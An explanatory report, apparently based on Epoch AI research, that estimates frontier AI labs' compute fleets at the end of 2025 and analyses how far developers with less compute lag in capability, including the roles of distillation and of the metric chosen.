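The largest fleet is 2.8 times the size of the smallest, while the largest run in the last column is 13 times the size of the smallest. Much of that 13-fold spread probably comes from the missing figures for Google's and Meta's newest models. Given the size of their fleets, Google and Meta very likely had enough chips for a run as large as Grok 4's.

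Grok 4, the record training run, used an estimated 246 million H100-hours. OpenAI's whole fleet of chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied that in about six days, Meta's in ten and SpaceXAI's in 17. No lab could do this in practice, because its chips are of different kinds, are spread across different sites and are needed for other work. Still, the run would have used only a small part of each lab's computing power over a year.

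xAI did not set the record with a large fleet that others later overtook. At the end of 2024, shortly before it released Grok-3, it had about half as much computing power as OpenAI, and no more than Anthropic. The 100,000 H100s that trained Grok-3 were about half of everything it had. Few other labs could commit their chips like that. OpenAI had far more users to serve, while xAI probably spent less on inference than on research in 2024.

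Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 to train frontier models, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 GPUs.

The estimates are too uncertain to show which lab had the most computing power, because DeepMind's interval contains all of OpenAI's. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that OpenAI was ahead of DeepMind is about 60%. Epoch AI is more confident about the lower ranks. It thinks Meta is unlikely to have led and SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

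### How 1.9 gigawatts becomes 1.74 million H100e

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its capacity over several years. It reported electrical power of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert power to chips.

Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo model, which draws a value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates the resulting number of H100e, and repeats this many times. The median of the results is the estimate, and the middle 90% is the interval.

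The model first adjusts the power figure, which OpenAI rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW. OpenAI did not say whether the figure covers only computing equipment or whole buildings, including their cooling. Epoch AI puts a 90% chance on it covering only computing equipment. If it covers whole buildings, the model divides it by between 1.1 and 1.7. The model also allows for OpenAI's total being slightly wrong, more likely too low than too high. These adjustments change the figure from 1,900 megawatts (MW) to 1,950 MW, with an interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

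Next, the model has to guess which chips used that power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years. Epoch AI therefore assumes that each year's additional power went to the mix of chips that Nvidia sold that year, with a delay of about three months for installation. With its share of the surrounding equipment, an H100 draws about 1,453 watts. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. One megawatt therefore supports

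1,000,000 / 1,453 = 688 H100e of H100s, or

2.53 × 1,000,000 / 2,090 = 1,211 H100e of GB200s

A fleet's computing power depends heavily on its mix of chips. OpenAI's 1,950 MW would have supported 1.34 million H100e if every chip were an H100, and 2.36 million if every chip were a GB200. The table below divides the growth in Epoch AI's median estimates by the growth in OpenAI's reported power.

| Period | Power added (MW) | H100e added | H100e per MW |
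|---|---|---|---|
| Up to end of 2023 | 200 | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 400 | 283,000 | 708 |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 1,357,000 | 1,044 |
| Total | 1,900 | 1,743,000 | 917 |

OpenAI's electrical power roughly tripled each year while its computing power roughly quadrupled, because its newer chips do more computation per watt. Its early fleet included many A100s, but by 2025 its new chips were a mix of the H100 and GB200 generations.

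Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It estimated the rate of spending at the end of each year and divided that by typical prices per chip-hour. For the end of 2025, this gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from electrical power. The two methods share few assumptions, so their agreement is good evidence. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method about 384,000. If the spending figures are right for both years, OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.2-fold in 2025, rather than the 4.5-fold implied by the power estimates.

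Anthropic's estimate also starts from power, but the figure comes from a competitor. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It assumes that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide fewer H100e per megawatt than the rest of Anthropic's fleet. The blended rate is 865 H100e per megawatt:

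1,377 MW × 865 = 1.19 million H100e

Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet than OpenAI's memo does. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, while the memo put its power at 74% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips could explain part of the difference. So could growth late in the year, because chips added then count fully in the year-end fleet but add little to the annual bill. The best independent support for the memo's figure is an Amazon campus in Indiana, which Epoch AI estimates held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, probably all for Anthropic.

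The intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic overlap, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a companion database, warns that overlapping intervals can mislead when two estimates share their errors. That applies here to some extent, because if OpenAI's figures describe whole buildings and not just computing equipment, its figure for Anthropic may too, and both estimates would then be too high.

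### Owning chips and using them

Ranking the labs by how much computing power they own would give a very different order. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owns around a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major independent lab that owned most of its computing power.

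Google's lead shrinks because DeepMind gets only part of the company's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 5.0 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were up and running. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. This half includes chips that outside customers rent, Anthropic among them, but also the chips that run DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI attributes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half to DeepMind:

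0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

That gives about 1.6 million H100e when applied to the running chips. The two percentages are largely guesses, and DeepMind's true share could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

Evidence from outside Epoch AI's model suggests that DeepMind gets a high share of Google's compute. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, put DeepMind's training alone at roughly 40% of the total. That is hard to reconcile with Alphabet's statement, because it would leave only a tenth for advertising, search and every other internal use. In Alphabet's accounts, a budget line that consists mostly of shared AI research came to $16.8 billion in 2025, compared with $19 billion of R&D expenses at OpenAI. Google also gets its computing more cheaply, since it designs its own chips and pays no cloud provider's margin. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind may have used around a million H100e for R&D,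 slightly more than OpenAI's roughly 900,000.

Meta has to divide its chips between its AI lab and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users. These recommender systems are now large models too, and much of Meta's advertising revenue depends on them. Epoch AI estimates that 52% of the 1.7 million H100e Meta had running at the end of 2025 went to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a range of 33% to 81%. Rented chips add about 90,000 H100e. Epoch AI calls the split "pretty rough" because Meta does not disclose one.

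SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all of its capacity was in two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and the company has published chip counts. Together the sites had about 554,000 H100e, and rented or smaller facilities probably added another 60,000. A slightly different version of Epoch AI's model gives a total of 635,000 because it includes some chance that the next part of Colossus 2 was already running.

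It is also debatable which chips to count for labs that rent them. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls, and Epoch AI leaves these out. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter. Epoch AI does include the chips that cloud companies use to serve Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for them. They make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. Counting both labs' chips the same way would widen OpenAI's lead over Anthropic. But OpenAI cannot move Microsoft's chips to research, so they do not help it train a large model, which is a good reason to leave them out.

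### Anthropic's spending and that of MiniMax and Z.ai

Epoch AI has not yet published estimates of Chinese developers' computing power comparable to those for American labs, which it began with because it knows them better. Spending is the nearest substitute. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's costs in 2025 with those of MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). MiniMax's accounts cover only nine months of that year and Z.ai's only six, so the table scales their costs up to a full year.

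| 2025, in $ million | Anthropic | MiniMax | Z.ai | Anthropic ÷ the other two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All expenses | 9,700 | 419 | 624 | 9.3 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 189 | 366 | 7.4 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 51 | 18 | 39 |

Anthropic therefore spent almost ten times as much as MiniMax and Z.ai together. The gap was narrowest in R&D compute and by far the widest in inference, the compute used to serve users. MiniMax and Z.ai had few paying customers by comparison, and Z.ai spent about 20 times as much on R&D compute as on inference. Comparing total compute would overstate how far the two companies trailed Anthropic in research.

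The sevenfold gap in R&D compute is uncertain. Scaling up a partial year assumes that spending stayed flat. If spending was rising, the Chinese companies' true totals were higher and the gap was smaller. Denain and Wu's twelve-month totals of $141 million and $216 million, which begin in 2024, would instead make the gap 11-fold. The two sets of figures also conflict, since MiniMax can hardly have spent $142 million in nine months of 2025 but only $141 million in the twelve months that contain them. Anthropic's costs come from press reports of its projections near the end of the year. The comparison leaves out ByteDance and Alibaba, two much larger Chinese companies that also train leading models.

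### Where the fleets stood in 2026

Epoch AI has not published estimates for the end of 2026, but evidence suggests that computing capacity is growing rapidly at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Because newer chips deliver more computation per dollar, Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple.

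Anthropic spends less on compute than OpenAI, but its spending is growing faster. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending has been growing 4x a year against OpenAI's 3x, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that these costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of the year, which implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion. If fourth-quarter spending only matches the third quarter's, Anthropic will have spent nearly $29 billion in 2026, or 57% of OpenAI's planned budget, up from 42% in 2025.

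Anthropic's capacity has probably grown less than its spending. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, the company usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded its supply and it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. Some outside forecasters still expected both companies to reach roughly the same power capacity, 5 to 6 GW, by the end of 2026.

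Anthropic gets part of its new capacity from SpaceX, the company behind the largest known training run. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI estimates that this left SpaceXAI with around 1.1 million of the two sites' 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. That is less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but nearly twice what SpaceXAI had then.

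SpaceX has since promised more of its chips to others. Google agreed to rent 110,000 of them, or about 280,000 H100e, from October 2026. Anthropic expects SpaceX to finish delivering everything it has agreed to supply in December, when Anthropic's payments are due to reach about $3.1 billion a month. Epoch AI forecasts that Colossus 2 alone will grow to about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, so SpaceXAI's share depends on whether SpaceX adds chips faster than it rents them out.

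## How far behind in capability does a lab with less compute end up?

Developers with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute have usually trailed them by four to eight months in capability. The compute gap alone would suggest a delay of about ten months, assuming that training compute grows 5x a year, training methods become 3x as efficient each year, and the follower uses its compute as well as the leader does. But followers seem to get more out of each unit of compute, perhaps two to four times as much, probably in part because they train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Whether the capability gap is shrinking depends on the measure, because the gap between two developers can narrow on one test while it widens on another.

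### How long the lags are

A capability lag is the time a developer or group takes to match a score that the frontier reached earlier. Epoch AI has measured it for Chinese models on the ECI. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last time the leading American model scored no higher. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. Up to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which had been released 14 months earlier.

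Like the look-back lag for compute, this measure grows until the follower releases something better. The best Chinese score in Epoch AI's table for December 2025 was 145.3, about 1.5 points below o3, which OpenAI had released in April. By mid-December, Chinese developers were therefore eight months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than o3 in January 2026, and its successor, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 in April. The first American model to beat that score by more than a point was Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so the lag had fallen to five months.

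The result also depends on whether the leader's model is dated from its announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it. The lag in December 2025 was one year if counted from the announcement.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months, or about 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening since October 2025, but the change is small compared with the revisions to the index. For example, Epoch AI illustrated the 7-point gap with the difference between o3 and GPT-5, but by December its table had those two models only 3 points apart.

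The four-month average lag for open-weight models covers only 2026, while the seven-month average for Chinese models goes back to 2023 and includes the long lag of early 2024. The difference between the averages therefore doesn't mean that open-weight models are ahead of Chinese ones. The two groups largely overlap, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

Measuring the lag only on release days gives a shorter estimate. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal web page, does this using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index in June 2026, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, so GLM-5.2 was still far behind the new leader even though it had quickly matched an old one.

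Open-weight models take longer to catch up on some kinds of task. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag in cyber capability by pairing each one with the closed models that performed about as well. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude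 Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had found lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so followers have been catching up faster.

The network attack is weaker evidence than the short tasks because AISI had few such simulations, and when a model stalled, AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The newest closed models had also just made unusually large gains. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

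Public benchmarks may make all these lags look too short, since developers can tune their models to well-known tests. One informal comparison found that open-weight models were almost twice as far behind on private tests as on public ones. That figure may be too high, because private testers often access open-weight models through outside hosting companies, some of which serve degraded versions.

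### The lag fell while the compute gap grew

China's capability lag shrank between May 2024 and December 2025 even as its compute gap grew, which suggests that compute alone does not determine capability. In May 2024, the largest training run to date was about four times the size of the largest known Chinese run, and the capability lag was at its peak of 14 months. By December 2025, the largest run was 20 times the size of the largest known Chinese run, and the lag was eight months.

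Part of the explanation is that the record run no longer produced the best model, so GPT-5 is a better point of comparison than Grok 4. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 used about 14 times as much compute as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, whose July 2025 version was among the best Chinese models that year. That gap is still large, but smaller than 20 times.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that the comparison also covers the period when reasoning models arrived, which gave labs a much larger gain in efficiency than most innovations do. Labs learned the new methods at different times, which could change the capability lag even if compute stayed the same. Ho would rather compare developers' total compute than their largest runs. He tentatively guesses that the gap in total compute between American and Chinese labs has stayed about the same, which would explain why the capability gap has too,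 but he lacks the data to check.

### Converting a compute gap into a lag

A lag in months and a gap in compute can be put on the same scale with the idea of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by compute efficiency. Doubling either one has the same effect on capability. If the leader's training compute grows by a factor of g each year and its efficiency by a factor of a, its effective compute grows by g × a. A follower that is T years behind then has an effective gap of

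effective gap = (g × a)^T

Suppose that training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, which is close to the 2.8x that *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* takes from earlier research on language models. Effective compute then grows 15x a year, and a seven-month lag is an effective gap of

15^(7/12) = 4.9

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have an effective gap of 10 if both were equally efficient. The gap is only 4.9, so the follower must get 10 / 4.9 = 2.1 times as much from each operation as the leader does on the same date.

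When the leader first reached this capability seven months earlier, its training compute was smaller than today's by a factor of 5^(7/12), or 2.6. The follower has matched that older model with about a quarter of the compute that model used. Improvements that reached everyone in the meantime account for a 1.9x saving, and the follower's own advantage accounts for the remaining factor of 2.1.

The follower's implied efficiency advantage is smaller if efficiency grows faster. If efficiency grows 6x a year, effective compute grows 30x a year, and the same seven-month lag is a 7.3x gap in effective compute. The follower is then only 1.4 times as efficient as the leader. The table shows the result for other lags.

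| Lag | Effective gap, efficiency growing 3x | Follower's relative efficiency | Effective gap, efficiency growing 6x | Follower's relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 7 months | 4.9 | 2.1 | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| 14 months | 24 | 0.4 | 53 | 0.2 |

If efficiency grows about 10x a year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute and a seven-month lag uses its compute no better than the leader does. If efficiency grows faster than that, the lab must be using its compute less well. So a claim that followers are more efficient depends as much on the assumed rate of progress as on the lag.

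The 5x growth in compute is just as questionable here, because it describes the largest runs, and the compute behind the most capable models grew much more slowly after GPT-4. If that compute grew only 1.5x a year and efficiency grew 3x, a seven-month lag would equal a 2.4x gap in effective compute, and the follower would be about four times as efficient as the leader. However, capability kept rising quickly in those years, which suggests that efficiency grew faster than 3x a year and offset the slower growth in compute.

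### Out-inventing or copying the leader

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, published in April 2026, Ho asks whether a lab with a tenth of the compute can compete at the frontier. Such a lab could find better methods faster than the leaders, copy their methods, or train on their models' outputs. Each approach can close the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, since a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

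Ho thinks the leading labs are more likely than labs with less compute to have the advantage in developing new techniques. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and some of the best ideas, such as the Transformer, save more compute the larger the run is. The leaders also pay better. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so the leaders pay about twice as much after adjusting for living costs. There is still a reasonable case that scarcity makes labs inventive. A lab short of chips has a strong incentive to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, while a lab planning an enormous run has more to lose if an untested idea fails. DeepSeek developed several well-regarded techniques while short of chips.

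The leaders also have the stronger track record. Google and OpenAI developed the modern Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. Ho accepts that these ideas may not have needed much compute to discover, but still finds it telling that they came from labs that had plenty.

Developers have sometimes copied, or nearly copied, a leading lab's advance within months. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and before DeepMind had published the details. The team's system, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for the original, and by Ho's rough estimate took half the compute. Several labs produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and Ho reports hearsay that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. Knowing that something is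 possible can persuade rivals to work on it.

But even a lab that understood a new method the day it was released would still have to train a model with it. If that takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. MiniMax and Z.ai also still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, so learning from others hasn't spared them the cost of research. Leaders can copy too, most easily from labs that publish their models, and researchers move between rich and poor labs in both directions. Ho cites an economic study in which a company's market value rose by 2–3% when firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. He acknowledges that this isn't directly comparable, but such an effect is far too small to replace nine-tenths of a lab's compute.

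### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model. In the original, strict sense, the "student" learns to reproduce the probabilities that the "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. People now also use the word for training on the teacher's finished text alone. In that case, a lab sends the teacher many questions, collects its answers, and trains its own model to predict those answers token by token.

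The follower gains more from distillation than the leader does, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. It also takes very little compute. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. One pass over that text with the 32-billion-parameter student takes

6 × 3.2e10 × 4e9 = 7.7e20 FLOP

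which is about a five-thousandth of the 4e24 FLOP behind R1. (This leaves out the original training of the student and the cost of having R1 write the examples.) The table shows how well the students did on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
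| Qwen-32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen-14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI found that distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. In the table, the 7-billion-parameter student keeps 95% of its teacher's score on MATH but only about 70% on AIME and GPQA. Distillation can therefore save a lab far more compute when it needs only one narrow skill than when it wants a generally capable model.

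There is less evidence on broad capability. Olmo 3, a fully open language model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training process, so Ho treats the factor of six as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. He also notes that the "mini" models OpenAI distils from its larger ones may have several times fewer parameters, judging by their speed. Yet in head-to-head votes, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

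The ECI separates those two models more clearly. In Epoch AI's December 2025 table, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5 mini scores 144.2. American models first clearly exceeded 144.2 in April 2025, so GPT-5 mini was a little under four months behind the frontier on the day both models came out. That is about the average lag of open-weight models, even though OpenAI had full access to the teacher model.

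A rival has to collect its training text from outside, but it can still collect a lot. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted exchanges from Claude. If each exchange was about 10,000 tokens long, the total would exceed 100 billion tokens, at least 25 times what DeepSeek used for the Qwen students. Nathan Lambert, a researcher whom Ho quotes, thinks this much text could noticeably improve a model's post-training.

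Distillation has limits. The students in the table get worse as they get smaller, and Ho would be surprised if a model a hundredth of its teacher's size could keep the same range of abilities. Distilled models may also look better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, and OpenAI's mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. Reasoning across many kinds of task seems to require reinforcement learning, which a follower has to run for itself. A leader can also keep its best model private or sell it only to selected customers, leaving followers to distill from an older one.

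Ho concludes that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. He doesn't think independent invention or copying favours the follower enough to make up the rest. He calls his evidence limited and says another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change his conclusion. He adds that if AI models start to speed up AI research substantially, the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap stays fixed, because the labs with the most compute can run more of the best models.

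The tenfold difference in compute between DeepSeek-R1 and o1 is consistent with a larger saving. But Epoch AI estimated o1's compute by assuming that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and added little compute in post-training, and R1 rivalled o1 on only some benchmarks.

### How quickly catching up gets cheaper

Another way to estimate how much compute a follower saves is to compare the compute used by pairs of models with similar scores. This gives a rate of catch-up efficiency, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a level that someone else has already reached. The compute figures must not come from test scores, or the argument would be circular. The pairs below use scores and compute estimates from Epoch AI and, for Kimi K2.5, its 2026 table.

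| Earlier model (ECI) | Later model (ECI) | Time between them | Fall in compute | Same fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (125.8) | Gemma 3 27B (130.7) | 24 months | 9x | 3x |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | Gemma 3 27B (130.7) | 9 months | 12x | 30x |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.6) | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 (141.8) | 3 months | 8x | 4,000x |
| Grok 4 (147.4) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 7 months | 86x | 3,000x |

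The yearly rates range from 3x to thousands, and the highest can't describe steady progress. If progress continued at 4,000x a year, a student could soon match the best models on a home computer. The highest rates arise because the comparison mixes improvement over time with existing differences between labs. If one lab is eight times as efficient as another and releases its model three months later, the whole difference counts as three months of progress, or about 4,000x a year. The rates also depend on which models are paired, since Grok 4 performed poorly for its size.

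The pair of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 is more useful as evidence about the labs themselves. General progress at 3x a year would account for a 1.3x saving over three months, leaving DeepSeek about six times as efficient as Anthropic. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute is so wide that DeepSeek's true advantage could be anywhere from 2x to 19x. Most of that range fits Ho's view that followers can save severalfold, but the upper part, which the pairs can't rule out, would make up for a tenfold compute gap, at least on the ECI. The pairs do suggest that a single yearly rate of catch-up efficiency is misleading unless it covers a long period.

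### The access effect and the performance effect

The evidence so far covers particular labs and a few recent years. Two theoretical papers address what should happen in general when developers with different budgets all benefit from better technology.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown treat a model's performance as the result of two conversions. Hardware turns money into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance. As both conversions improve over time, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, which they call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

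Training a model to classify images from a standard collection with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell 200-fold, or nearly fourfold a year, which let many more people train such a model. But anyone with $1,000 to spend in 2021 could train a much better one.

Together the two effects produce a lag. In the paper's example, a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual each keep their budgets fixed. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches a new capability first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the large investor has capabilities that neither of the others has. If the cost of a given performance falls fourfold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches it about 20 months after the leader. The lag is shorter when everyone's budget is growing, because the follower's effective compute takes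 less time to grow tenfold.

Leaders therefore keep their advantage as long as better performance is still valuable, but the advantage fades as performance approaches a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute makes almost no difference there. But a small lead can be very valuable in direct competition, such as automated trading or a lawsuit, where the better side takes most of the reward. Pilz, Heim and Brown also acknowledge that, in practice, improvements don't reach everyone equally. Leading labs keep many of their methods secret, and some design their own chips, both of which lengthen the lag.

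### Diminishing returns to a larger budget

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, gives the argument a precise form. It starts from a scaling law for the error, or loss, that a language model makes in predicting text:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute. The 1.7 is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Halving the rest takes nearly 90 times as much compute.

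The "meek" developer in the model always spends $1,000 on training. Its effective compute still grows, because hardware becomes 1.4 times better each year and algorithms 2.8 times better, or 3.9x together. The leading developer gets the same improvements and also increases its spending 3.6x a year, so its effective compute grows 14x. The difference in loss between them after t years is

ΔL = 1070 × [(3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

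where C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 1e20 FLOP. The next table works this out and adds the meek developer's lag in time, which follows from the same growth rates.

| Years since the start | Leader's compute ÷ meek developer's | Difference in loss | Meek developer's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 6 months |
| 3.3 | 67 | 0.20 | 19 months |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
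| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

Because of diminishing returns, the difference in loss peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks towards zero. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, the peak comes after about ten years.

However, on these assumptions the meek developer falls nearly six months further behind every year for as long as the trends continue, even though the two models become almost equally good at predicting text.

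Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson's model describes learning to predict a fixed body of human text, and they are uncertain whether it applies to reinforcement learning or to training on model-generated text. They also acknowledge that a very small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in ability. For example, only a few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so learning it barely lowers the loss. Their check against real data was inconclusive. Using parameter count as a rough proxy for compute, they found that the performance gap between small and leading models was either constant or growing.

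### Why the choice of metric matters

A year later, the same research group showed in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) that whether a gap closes depends on the mathematical form of the metric used to measure it. They call a metric "meek" if the difference between two developers eventually disappears even when one increases its compute exponentially faster, and "mighty" if the difference persists.

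Any metric with an upper limit, such as a benchmark scored from 0 to 100%, is meek because both developers eventually approach the limit. A metric without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Fogelson and colleagues derive this threshold by taking logarithms twice. If one developer's compute grows 14x a year and the other's 3.9x, the logarithm of each grows linearly, and the ratio of the two logarithms approaches a constant of about 1.9. Taking logarithms again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, so the gap never closes on a metric that grows this fast or faster.

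Two metrics of almost the same skill can fall on opposite sides of the boundary. Suppose a task has many steps, the leader's model fails at 1% of them and the follower's at 2%, and both later cut their error rates tenfold. The longest task a model completes half the time has about 0.69 / (error rate) steps.

| | Leader, before | Follower, before | Leader, after | Follower, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
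| Success rate per step | 99% | 98% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Longest task completed half the time | 69 steps | 35 steps | 693 steps | 347 steps |

The difference in success rate has shrunk from 1 percentage point to 0.1, while the difference in task length has grown from about 35 steps to about 350. Both measures are valid. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers, one who checks a model's work every few hours and wants each piece to be right, and one who wants to hand over the longest possible job. The first will gradually stop noticing the difference between an expensive model and a cheap one, but the second will keep paying for the larger model.

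Research that Fogelson and colleagues cite finds that general capability scores like the ECI rise roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. If so, two developers whose compute stays tenfold apart will stay about the same number of points apart, and if the compute gap grows, so will the score gap. Followers could then lag steadily on the ECI and still become good enough for a growing number of uses.

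These results describe the distant future, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that gaps on a meek metric widen at first and may take a long time to close. Their analysis also assumes that improvements in technique reach everyone. If leaders keep more of their methods secret, followers will converge more slowly, though they will still converge eventually as long as some progress is shared. None of this applies where only rank matters, as when a contract goes to the best model even if its lead is small.

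### Catching up on a public leaderboard

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, tested for convergence with data from LM Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a 100-point lead means the higher-rated model wins about 64% of the time.

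Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold, so the gaps didn't shrink only because the leading labs each released more models.

Raman and colleagues also found that developers tended to improve more where they were weaker. For each new release by 12 developers, they compared the gain in a category, such as coding or creative writing, with the developer's previous distance from its best rival in that category. An extra 10 points of distance was associated with 4.8 points of extra improvement. Some of this could be chance, because a model that scored badly by bad luck will tend to be followed by one that scores better. Their checks suggest that chance doesn't explain the whole pattern.

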